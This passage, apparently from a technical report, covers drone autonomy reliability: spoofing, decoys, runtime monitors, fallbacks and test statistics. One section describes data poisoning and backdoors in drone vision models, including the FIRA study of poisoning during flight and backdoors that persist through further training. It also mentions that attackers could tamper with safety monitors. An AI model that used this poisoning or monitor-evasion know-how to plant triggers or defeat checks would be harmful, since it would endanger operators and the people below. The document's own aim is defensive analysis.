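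Software can do a less demanding check using only the broadcasts. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes searching the broadcasts for abrupt inconsistencies in position. An aircraft that appears to move 5 kilometres in one second would be flying at 18,000 kilometres per hour, so the report must be wrong. A false track that moves at a believable speed would pass this test.

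### Decoys and altered appearance

Target recognition depends on an object's appearance revealing what it is. A decoy is a worthless object made to look like a target, which causes false alarms. Camouflage makes a target look like something else, which causes missed detections.

Altered appearance can also mislead a drone about distance. Researchers at UC Irvine found that such deception could draw commercial target-tracking drones close enough for someone to catch them, or make them crash. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturers DJI and HoverAir. A laser rangefinder would measure distance independently, but it adds weight and uses power.

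The main defence against decoys is a second sensor that measures something harder to imitate, such as heat or movement. Suppose 10 tanks stand among 40 decoys and a camera labels all 50 as tanks, so its precision is 20 percent. An infrared check that rejects 80 percent of the decoys and 10 percent of the tanks leaves 8 decoys and 9 tanks, which raises precision to 53 percent. The army has to pay for the sensor and misses one real tank in ten. If the enemy then puts heaters in the decoys, much of the gain disappears.

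### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples or updates a model learns from, so that they are no longer genuine samples of the world. It can create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model fail when a certain feature, called a trigger, is present. The model may behave normally the rest of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor.

Provenance records show who collected and labelled each image, so engineers can remove everything from a compromised source. But they require careful record-keeping, and they don't show whether the enemy staged a scene that a trusted unit photographed. An army can also restrict updating, for example by letting a drone learn only from images that people have reviewed. If the review takes two days and the enemy changes its camouflage every week, the drones will be out of date for two days in seven.

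Poisoned data can do more harm when systems share model updates. The thesis *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption* warns that drone swarms that learn together are vulnerable to it. Scaleout's proposal to combine updates from many ground stations would need protection against this. Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) found that two kinds of backdoor kept working as models continued to learn and evaded leading defences.

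### Drones that learn in flight

Some drones update their models during a mission, often using labels the model itself has assigned to new camera images. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., USENIX Security Symposium, 2026) examines how an opponent could exploit this by controlling part of what the drone sees. In its example, a drone learns to associate enemy tanks with a feature the enemy has added. When the drone encounters a tank without the feature, it loses the target and hovers, exposed to capture.

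When a drone is lost, the enemy may have it, and the army has only the original model and whatever the drone transmitted. FIRA is a method for using these to find out whether poisoning caused the loss.

Before the flight, FIRA maps how data passes between the drone's software modules. It also ranks groups of neurons that each detect one kind of visual feature by how much they influence the model's outputs. During the flight, the drone sends back selected telemetry and the updated values of the top-ranked groups. After a crash, investigators start from the first abnormal motor command and trace the messages backwards to see whether the model was involved. They then insert the updated values into their copy of the model and use an existing tool to scan it for a backdoor.

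The researchers simulated four missions on four versions of autopilot software, at three data rates each, for a total of 48 crashes. The table gives results for the complete poisoned models on one of those versions.

| Mission | Ordinary accuracy before poisoning | Ordinary accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 98.4% | 92.6% | 61.1% |
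| Recognising a location | 99.1% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Landing | 98.8% | 83.9% | 82.0% |

An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed nothing wrong with the target-following model, although it would probably have raised suspicion about the location model.

FIRA correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes (95.8 percent) to poisoning. But poisoning caused every crash in the experiment, so this figure measures only recall. It doesn't show how often FIRA would attribute a crash to poisoning when wind or a dead battery had caused it.

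Huang and colleagues claim that sending only 5 percent of the neuron groups was enough to detect poisoning, but this is the low end of their results. One case study used 50 of the 960 groups, while the smallest selection in the main results was 70, or 7 percent. The landing tests used 15 to 33 percent and still identified only 55 percent of the poisoned labels. Sending more groups did not always help. In one target-following case, detection worked with fewer than about 100 groups, failed at about 100 because the added groups behaved normally and masked the signs of poisoning, and worked again with more.

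The transmission time is also uncertain. The paper reports 1.8 seconds, but by its own figures, 70 groups contain about 100,000 four-byte values, which would take 32 seconds to send at 0.1 megabits per second. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If sending takes 32 seconds, a drone could crash before it finished sending the update that caused the crash.

All the flights were simulated, using one model of quadcopter and one small neural network that took sensor input only from cameras. The researchers also assumed a secure link with no jamming, which is optimistic for a military drone. FIRA is a promising way to investigate a loss and protect the remaining drones, but it doesn't prevent the first crash.

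### When one cause misleads every sensor

Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if a false reading in one would not usually affect the others. Agreement is weaker evidence when a single cause can make several sensors fail together (common-cause failure), and an adversary can deliberately create such a cause.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone is spoofing a drone's position. The drone's two satellite receivers agree, but they would almost certainly agree whether the signals were genuine or one transmitter were deceiving both, so the chance of spoofing is still about 1 percent. If a ground radar also matches the reported position, and would match a false one only 2 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule the chance of spoofing falls to about 1 in 5,000.

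Several instruments can agree on a false position if they rely on the same falsified signal. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lists wrong clocks, false terrain warnings and errors in combined inertial and satellite positions among the symptoms of spoofing. An inertial sensor starts out independent, but many aircraft use satellite positions to correct its drift, so a false satellite position can introduce the same error into the inertial position. Likewise, ten ground receivers that pick up the same false ADS-B broadcast provide no more evidence of the aircraft's position than one receiver would.

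Using several satellite systems, a precaution that RTÉ mentions, helps if only one is affected, but less if an opponent interferes with all of them at once. Engineers need to identify what single action could mislead several sources, and keep at least one source that it would not affect.

### Holding fire on any doubt

A cautious army might program a weapon to hold fire whenever any check fails. If five independent checks each fail by accident in 2 percent of valid attacks, the rule blocks about 10 percent of those attacks (1 − 0.98⁵). But an opponent who can make one check fail at will can block them all. The opponent only has to cause a failed check, not get false data accepted, and each added check may provide another way to do so.

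When a drone is targeting trucks, a blocked attack is usually a tolerable loss, and far better than killing civilians. But if an air defence gun holds fire, an attack drone could hit a barracks. Civil airspace has the same problem if drones land whenever their position is in doubt, because one transmitter could then stop deliveries across a city.

If a weapon fires despite doubts about its data, an opponent could influence what it hits. A better rule would block only the actions that depend on the doubtful data. A drone following a truck by camera can keep following it without satellite navigation. But if it needs a satellite position to confirm that the truck is inside the permitted area, it should not attack until another source confirms the location, because a false position could make a house outside the boundary appear to be inside it.

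## Detecting unreliable data during flight

A drone must detect doubtful data during flight so that it can block only the actions that depend on them. Engineers call the software that does this a runtime monitor. Nobody has labelled the scene below, so the monitor can't compare the drone's outputs with correct ones and relies on indirect evidence instead.

| Question | What the monitor examines | What the result can justify |
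|---|---|---|
| Is this picture unlike the training pictures? | One frame | Ignoring the model's answer for that frame |
| Have conditions changed? | A batch of recent frames | Slowing down or relying on another sensor |
| How often is the model wrong now? | Many outputs, plus an assumption about how common targets are | Switching the model off, or retraining it |

A detectable change in the data may not matter to the decision that relies on them. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, illustrate this with police districts. An even rise in calls across a city changes the data without changing the best district boundaries, but if some calls move to another neighbourhood, the old boundaries may become a poor choice. Similarly, a drone might recognise every truck over unfamiliar crops, yet miss them all when a new paint scheme alters only a few pixels.

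### Scoring unusual pictures

An out-of-distribution score measures how much one input differs from the training data. Most methods compare the features that a network extracts from a picture, because distances between raw pixels mean little. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the picture's list of features, μ is the average list in training, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, this is just the distance from the average divided by the usual spread. If trucks in training average 10 with a spread of 2, a picture with a value of 18 scores 4. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

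An ambulance whose features resemble a truck's will get a low unfamiliarity score, so this method can miss a misidentification, just as the confidence scores it is meant to check can. A high score doesn't prove an error either. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They therefore recommend separate monitors for the operating domain (such as weather limits), for unfamiliar inputs, and for signs that the model itself is failing.

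Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested ready-made detectors on aerial images. They trained three image classifiers on one collection of scenes, RESISC45, then tested them on the same kinds of scene from two other collections, AID and UC Merced. The accuracy of the weakest classifier, ResNet-18, fell from 97.5 to 88.2 percent on AID and from 98.2 to 84.4 percent on UC Merced. That of the strongest, a vision transformer, fell from 97.9 to 93.3 percent and from 98.8 to 91.5 percent.

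Almansour and Tonguz report results for six methods that score one image at a time, using the ResNet-18 network and the UC Merced image dataset. The methods' AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, was between 0.71 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83 to 88 percent of the familiar ones, which would make the alarm almost useless. They were fast, taking 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, though a small drone's computer would probably be slower.

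Even a perfect score would have had limited value, because ResNet-18 still classified 84 percent of the UC Merced images correctly. A monitor that rejected all of them would have discarded more than five correct answers for every wrong one.

### Detectors that can answer "unknown"

An open-set detector can report an unknown object instead of ignoring it or giving it one of the known labels. The main difficulty is telling unknown objects from background clutter. This distinction matters because a drone must avoid an unfamiliar aircraft but can safely fly towards a patch of cloud.

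*Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* (Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos, 2025) adds a very small neural network to the detector RT-DETR. The network combines several confidence measures, including how well an object's features match each known class, and classifies each detection as a known object, an unknown object or background. It trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor and slows the detector only from 28 to 27 frames a second. On real flight footage, it separated the three groups with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the detector's own confidence score. On everyday photographs, the figures were 0.89 and 0.64.

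These averages don't show the trade-off between rejecting unknown objects and accepting known ones. When a version that separated only known from unknown objects could let no more than 5 percent of unknown objects pass as known, it accepted just 69 percent of the known objects in the flight footage. Raising the limit to 20 percent increased that to 84 percent. The three-way version also removed many false alarms from the background, which raised average precision on artificially degraded images from 49.6 to 58.7 percent. But on flight footage that included unknown objects, its average precision was 39.1 percent, lower than that of several simpler methods.

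The "unknown" objects were new to the detector, but the added network had trained on other examples of them. When the team trained the network on substitutes instead, such as an unrelated set of drone pictures, the AUROC for separating known from unknown objects fell from 0.90 to between 0.82 and 0.87, slightly worse than an earlier method. In a three-way test of known objects, unknown objects and background, the network trained on the best substitute still separated objects from background very well (AUROC above 0.95), but its AUROC for separating known from unknown objects was only 0.72.

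That weakness is tolerable in collision avoidance, because a drone should steer around both known and unknown objects. It is the most important error in targeting, because the unknown object may be an ambulance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. Suppose engineers accept a 10 percent error rate. They take 999 labelled pictures that the model never trained on and give each a score of 1 minus the confidence the model assigned to the correct label. They find the 900th smallest score, say 0.7. In flight, the software includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model assigns 0.55 to "truck" and 0.35 to "armoured vehicle", both go into the set, and a drone programmed to be cautious would hold its fire.

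The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted error rate. It holds for any model, however badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets.

Conformal prediction also works for positions. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied it to a landing system that draws a box around the runway and then looks for the runway's corners inside it. If the box cuts off a corner, the later steps go wrong. The team measured how far each side of the box fell short on calibration images, then moved each side outwards by a margin that covered nearly all of those cases. Because any of the four sides can fail, a total error rate of 10 percent allows only 2.5 percent per side.

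The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the new and calibration pictures would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each label is can break it even if the objects look the same as before. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney-disease models met a 90 percent target on patients like those used for calibration. On patients from another database, the sets contained the right answer only 21 to 25 percent of the time. A drone's figures might be better or worse, but the guarantee does not limit how far they could fall.

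Engineers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating with labelled pictures from the new place. An army may be able to do this before a mission but not during one. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average. With 950 civilian vehicles and 50 tanks, the sets could be right for 893 of the vehicles and just 7 of the tanks and still reach 90 percent.

### Checking whether measurements fit together

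A consistency check can expose an error even when the model's confidence is at its maximum. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle 300 metres away, with a typical error of 15 metres, and a laser puts it at 240 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The expected disagreement is √(15² + 2²), or about 15 metres, but the actual disagreement is 60 metres, about four times as large. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 measurements. At least one sensor is almost certainly wrong, though the check can't show which.

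*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation to work with a single camera. A neural network finds the four corners of a runway and estimates its own error for each. Software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then works out where the corners should appear from there. It divides each mismatch by the expected error, squares the results and adds them up. Four corners supply eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for checking.

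In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all four corners, so the sum was large. When the team introduced the same error into its validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. This is strong evidence that the check detects one kind of mistake, but the team did not test many others.

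The threshold has to be strict enough that normal errors rarely trigger the alarm. If they trigger it 1 percent of the time and the system checks 30 independent frames a second, there will be a false alarm about every three seconds. The method also needs accurate error estimates from the network, because estimates that are too small cause false alarms and estimates that are too large hide faults. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing their estimates by about 20 percent for safety-critical use.

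Shared errors are harder to detect. If the camera's mount tilts, all four corners shift together, so a wrong orientation fits them almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault when the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated.

### Changes over many frames and the cost of waiting

Scores for single images are noisy, so some monitors compare a batch of recent images with the training set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If half the training images have a brightness below 100 but only a tenth of the latest batch do, the gap is at least 0.4. A gap that large is unlikely to occur by chance in a batch of 64 images.

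Almansour and Tonguz tried eight such methods from two free software libraries, using batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger batches generally made a shift easier to detect. The Cramér–von Mises test consistently detected the shift to UC Merced even with 16 images, while a method based on Hellinger distance did poorly with small batches. The published timings exclude the time needed to collect a batch, because that depends on the camera and the mission. Collecting the batch may account for most of the delay on a fast drone.

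A monitor that needs 20 frames from a camera taking 10 frames a second must wait two seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time.

| Frames needed | Time at 10 frames per second | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 16 | 1.6 s | 48 m |
| 20 | 2 s | 60 m |
| 32 | 3.2 s | 96 m |
| 64 | 6.4 s | 192 m |

The wait can be nearly twice as long if the batches don't overlap. When fog begins halfway through a batch, the clear frames may hide it until the end of the next batch. Testing the latest 64 frames after every new frame avoids this, but it uses more computing power and creates more chances for a false alarm. A faster camera helps less than its frame rate would imply, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

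Video can also cause false alarms that a test on separate images won't reveal. A drone crossing one large wheat field may record 64 pictures of wheat. Each picture could resemble images in the training set, but the batch as a whole would look nothing like a training set full of towns, forests and roads.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may know that conditions have changed without knowing how much less accurate the model has become. The simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence, but this works only if the model is well calibrated, and calibration often fails when conditions change.

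*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error using 71 recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China, made over three days in November 2022 as the sea varied from fairly calm to rough. The researchers trained each of eight detectors on a single recording to tell targets from wave echoes, then tested it on the other 70. They had the correct labels, so they could compare each method's estimate with the detector's actual error rate.

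| Method | Average mistake in the estimated error rate, two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Four other methods based on confidence | 27.1–32.0 points | 31.4–36.0 points |
| Comparison with training labels | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| The same, with a threshold for odd results | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The averages give equal weight to each range of true error rates, so that the many easy recordings don't outweigh the hard ones. The confidence-based methods did worst when the detector was failing badly, and they erred in the dangerous direction by overestimating its accuracy.

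The new methods compare the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Suppose 10 percent of the training echoes came from targets, and the detector now reports targets in 40 percent of echoes. If the true share is still 10 percent, at least 30 percent of all its classifications must be wrong, even if its confidence scores are high.

This reasoning fails if the true share has changed. If a fleet has arrived, a detector that reports it correctly will appear to be wrong. Errors can also cancel out. A detector that mistakes ten boats for waves and ten waves for boats reports the same total as a perfect one. The approach is therefore better suited to a fixed radar monitoring familiar waters than to a drone entering a town where nobody knows how many vehicles are military.

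### Handing control to a simpler program

An alarm is useful only if the drone can switch to a safer way of flying. In runtime assurance, a complex program such as a neural network flies the drone as long as a monitor's checks pass. If a check fails, control switches to a simple program that engineers have verified for a stated range of conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) traces this arrangement to an older design called Simplex. According to *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), the industry standard ASTM F3269 adopts the same idea for drones.

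The switch must happen while the simple program can still prevent an accident. For a drone approaching a wall, that requires a distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t is the monitor's delay and a is its braking. At 30 metres per second, with a two-second delay and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 + 150 = 210 metres. Halving the delay saves 30 metres. Flying at 20 metres per second instead cuts the total to about 107 metres, so slowing down in doubtful conditions may help more than a better monitor.

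Runtime assurance should let engineers update the neural network without repeating the safety argument for the whole aircraft. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems does not allow this. The backup program also needs trustworthy data. If it uses the same spoofed satellite position as the neural network, switching to it does not correct the error. An attacker might also tamper with the monitor, so *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* proposes a final safeguard outside the digital system.

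*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) suggests that overriding a trained network is not always the best response to unreliable position data. In its simulation, about 65 delivery drones modelled on the MK30 adjusted their speeds to stay 100 metres apart, with their positions falsified by up to 60 metres. One safeguard overrode the network's commands when they broke a safety rule. Another left the commands unchanged but gave the network pessimistic positions, which made a pair of drones appear up to 84 metres closer together.

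The pessimistic positions reduced violations of the 100-metre minimum from 0.24 per run to 0.02, but the overrides made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei say this is because the safety rule looked only one second ahead and disrupted manoeuvres that the network had learned to spread over many seconds. The override's advantage is that engineers can prove its commands satisfy the rule whatever the network does.

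Using pessimistic positions also increased violations when navigation was accurate, from 0.02 per run to 0.08. Over 100 runs, that is only 8 violations instead of 2, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the increase is a reason to use pessimistic positions only when a monitor has found poor navigation.

Monitors can also examine a drone's behaviour. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) looked for hesitation, meaning erratic changes of course, in more than 5,000 simulated flights around obstacles. The monitor gave its first warning an average of 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. But this kind of monitor cannot detect errors that leave the drone flying steadily. Between 11 and 36 percent of dangerous situations occurred without clear hesitation beforehand, and 26 to 50 percent of hesitations led to no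 danger.

### Fallbacks for three kinds of aircraft

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulated driving that a vehicle could stay physically safe while following faulty high-level commands. An attack drone could likewise avoid obstacles while flying toward the wrong target, so its fallback has to cover the mission as well as the flight.

| Aircraft | Possible fallback | What it requires | Remaining danger |
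|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Hover, return to base or land at a surveyed site | Battery power and a reliable height | Landing on a road or a person |
| Aircraft in shared airspace | Hold a predictable course and warn others | A working radio and room around it | Others may still trust its false position |
| Attack drone without a radio link | Break off and fly to a preset empty area | Navigation that jamming can't defeat | A live warhead comes down somewhere |

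The delivery drone has the most options, but the right one depends on which data have failed. If the satellite position is doubtful, the drone can often hold its position by using a camera to track the ground. If the height is doubtful, an automatic landing is a poor choice because the software may stop the propellers too early, as it did on the two MK30s in Oregon. Hovering gives the drone time to check another sensor, but only until the battery runs low.

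An aircraft that detects unreliable position data in shared airspace should usually keep to a predictable course and report the problem, so that other aircraft can leave more room. A sudden stop or descent might avoid one hazard but create another for aircraft behind or below. If the position error has grown from 10 metres to 60, another aircraft that keeps 50 metres from the reported position could hit it.

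The attack drone can't get help during flight, so its commander has to decide before launch what it will do if its data becomes unreliable. Continuing the attack is defensible only if the doubtful data doesn't affect what the target is, where it is or who is near it. Otherwise the drone has to break off early. Suppose a winged drone flying at 30 metres per second first detects its target from 80 metres away, and its monitor needs 60 metres of flight to raise an alarm. In the remaining 20 metres, a turn at a 45-degree bank moves the drone only about 2 metres to one side, which is too little to protect people near the explosion. For the alarm to come in time, the commander must require the drone to identify its target from further away or to circle before it attacks.

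### Handing the decision to a person

If the radio link works, the drone can ask a person to decide. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues propose this for rescue drones in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021). In their example, a drone trained without images of snow detects a possible victim in the snow with a confidence of 0.43. It sends video to an operator, who can confirm the find, reject it or ask for more images. The drone returns to autonomous operation when its vision becomes reliable again. Abraham and colleagues limit the proposal to tasks in which people have time to react, and did not measure how well it works.

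Sensors may detect a hazard well before a human supervisor learns of it. Abraham and colleagues recount the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. Its software detected a woman crossing the road six seconds before the impact, but classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before the impact, and Uber had not designed it to alert the person supervising the car. US crash investigators said the supervisor had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about supervisors' complacency.

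Alarms also tend to arrive together, because one fog bank or jammer can affect every drone in an area. If 12 drones raise alarms at once and the operator takes 30 seconds over each, the last drone waits five and a half minutes before the operator looks at it. Abraham and colleagues suggest handling the most urgent cases first and letting the other drones make their own best decisions. This keeps the queue manageable, but those drones then act without an operator when their decisions are least reliable.

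Automation bias can weaken a person's decision even when there is enough time. It is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. The experiment did not measure error rates among trained drone crews, but the Patriot crews of 2003 faced a similar problem when their screens showed a wrong label and they had little time to question it.

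A handover might therefore work better if the operator sees the video before the software's label, and if the alarm identifies the check that failed. The operator needs time to absorb both. If detection takes 2 seconds, the radio link 1 second and the decision 20 seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 690 metres before it receives an answer. The drone needs to hover or circle somewhere safe while it waits, so even a drone with a human supervisor needs an automatic fallback.

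## What tests can and cannot show

Monitors and fallbacks have to work the first time a drone needs them, so engineers test them before use, along with the rest of the drone. A clean test record is evidence about the conditions the testers tried. How strongly it supports a claim about a real mission depends on how many trials the testers ran and how they chose them.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

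Suppose a drone completes n test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure to show that a drone's failure rate is below one in 1,000. A drone with a higher failure rate would pass that test less than one time in 20. If one flight fails, the testers need about 4,700 flights in total to show the same thing.

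A test that requires 3,000 flights without a failure can reject drones that meet the reliability requirement. If the requirement is no more than one failure in 1,000 flights, a drone that fails on one flight in 10,000 still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once during the test.

Reliability requirements quickly become impractical to test as they get stricter. Showing that a drone meets the British telemetry project's strictest limit, one failure in a million hours, takes about 3 million hours without a failure. A national fleet that flew 10,000 hours a day would need 300 days, and nobody could change the software during that time.

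### What counts as a separate trial

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2,970 of the 3,000 flights were in clear weather and 30 in snow, the bound for snow alone is 3/30, or 10 percent. An army that relied on the overall figure for a winter campaign could face a failure rate 100 times higher than it expected.

Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 separately in each of 20 conditions takes about 60,000 flights, or 3,000 per condition. But if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000 in every condition, about one of the 20 tests would have no failures by chance. To be 95 percent confident in all 20 bounds at once, the army would need about 6,000 flights in each condition, or 120,000 in total.

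Flying more drones at once doesn't necessarily help. If 100 drones with the same software fly over the same field on the same morning, their cameras record nearly the same scene, and one misleading shadow can fool them all. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of flights, m is the number of drones that fly together, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 100 drones fly together on each of 30 mornings, there are 3,000 flights. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 275 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If the drones always succeed or fail together, they are worth only 30. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare.

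If 100 drones running identical software fly over 100 scenes that the testers picked independently, the flights count as 100 trials of how the software handles different scenes. But 1,000 frames from one video are closer to one trial than to 1,000.

### Labelled pictures and designed experiments

Since live flights are slow and expensive, testers combine them with other methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
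|---|---|---|
| Held-out dataset | Average accuracy on thousands of labelled pictures | Objects and weather missing from the collection |
| Designed experiment | Which conditions, alone or together, cause errors | Rare failures |
| Simulation | Responses to events too rare or dangerous to stage | Physical effects that the programmers left out |
| Synthetic data | The effect of changing one feature of a picture | Differences between artificial and real pictures |
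| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Delays, overloads and faulty connections | Effects of real air, dust and vibration |
| Live trial | Faults that nobody thought to simulate | Failures too rare to appear in a few flights |
| Monitored early use | Conditions that no planner expected | Errors that nobody can check or report |

A held-out dataset consists of labelled pictures that the developers did not use for training. Ten thousand pictures of trucks are enough to measure recall to within about one percentage point, if the pictures are independent. The test pictures should come from different flights than the training pictures. If a developer shuffles the frames of one video and holds back every tenth, the model trains on near copies of the test pictures, and its score will be too high.

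Reusing a held-out dataset to choose between models also inflates the winner's score. If a team tests 50 versions of a model on the same 400 pictures, and each version has a true accuracy of 80 percent, the best one will typically score about 84 or 85 percent by chance alone. Retesting that version on new pictures would remove this inflation.

A designed experiment varies several conditions according to a plan so that testers can separate their effects. The Air Force test disclosed in 2021 changed three things at once, which made its poor result hard to explain. Changing one thing at a time has a different weakness, as these made-up recall figures show.

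| | Shallow camera angle | Steep camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| No snow | 95% | 88% |
| Snow | 90% | 40% |

Recall falls to 40 percent when snow and the steep angle occur together, because the two conditions interact. A tester who tried them separately would find losses of 5 and 7 points and might expect 83 percent recall with both. Five conditions with two settings each have 32 combinations, but testing a well-chosen 16 can show the effect of each condition and each pair, provided that interactions among three or more conditions are weak.

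Defence testers adopted these methods slowly. *Informing the Warfighter*, an article in the statistics magazine CHANCE, quotes a 1998 National Research Council review that found defence testers were not taking full advantage of modern statistics. The article also says that testers can't control some conditions in a realistic trial, such as the weather or the people operating the equipment. They can record those conditions and randomise the order of flights, so that one foggy week does not affect only one camera setting.

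Testers also have to choose which conditions to vary. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report by US universities for the FAA, found that extreme wind shear and turbulence significantly degrade drone flight at low altitude in cities. Researchers know less about these winds than about the weather that ordinary light aircraft face. Accident records offer limited guidance because data on drone accidents and hazards are scarce.

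A designed experiment is better at finding weaknesses than at showing that failures are rare. For example, 20 flights in each of 16 combinations of test conditions, or 320 flights in total, can at best show that the average failure rate is below about 1 percent.

### Simulators and synthetic pictures

A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight and stage collisions without harming anyone. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says that live testing of every combat scenario is not feasible, so the office needs simulation to cover the rest. But simulated results apply to real flights only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. If a simulated lidar never returns an echo from dust, even a million flights will not reveal that dust can confuse the altimeter.

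If the simulator is accurate, a million simulated flights without a failure suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits an effect that would make one real flight in ten fail. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, to the expected failure rate. More simulations would not reduce this figure, but checking the simulator against real flights could.

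Checking a simulator against live tests is called validation. *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach* (Thomas and Dickinson, 2015) describes the difficulty of comparing a few live results with hundreds of simulated ones. One way to compare them is to simulate the exact conditions of a live flight many times and see whether the live result falls within the simulated range. For example, if a simulated drone first detects a truck at 380 to 520 metres in 95 percent of runs, and the real drone detects it at 290 metres, the simulator has probably left something out.

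Agreement between a simulator and a handful of live flights is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. Suppose it predicts that 95 percent of missions will succeed, but the true figure is 80 percent. The chance that five live missions all succeed, and so fail to reveal the error, is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With 20 missions, the chance drops to about 1 percent. The live flights should also be spread across the conditions in which the drone will operate, because a simulator that matches reality on a calm day may be wrong about gusts.

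Synthetic data are artificial examples, such as computer-generated pictures of tanks. Because the software places the tank in the picture, its position is already known and nobody has to label it by hand. Deng (2023) explains in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that developers can also control each feature separately and create scenes that are hard to photograph. A tester can therefore keep the tank, the light and the background the same and change only the camera angle.

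Deng describes an experiment in which the US Army Research Laboratory found that a recognition model did worst on images taken from directly above. Its performance improved as the camera moved further away and the view became less steep. The researchers suggested that the model had learned from pictures taken on the ground. Finding such a weakness before a flight is useful even if the test images are not perfectly realistic.

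Deng warns of a "reality gap", small differences between synthetic and real data that a model can learn to exploit. If every synthetic tank has unnaturally sharp edges, a model may learn to look for those edges instead of tanks. It will then do well on other synthetic pictures but badly on real ones. Too much synthetic data in training can make the problem worse. Developers can measure the gap by photographing a real scene, recreating it on a computer, and comparing the model's answers on the two images. They should not use synthetic pictures alone to decide whether a drone is ready.

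### From the laboratory to early use

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the drone's real computer, and sometimes its real sensors, to a simulator. The computer receives artificial sensor signals and sends back motor commands as if it were flying. This can reveal faults that would not appear in a test on a desktop computer. If recognition takes 20 milliseconds on the desktop but 120 on the drone, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels an extra 3 metres before each result. Engineers can also unplug a sensor during the simulated flight to see whether the fallback works.

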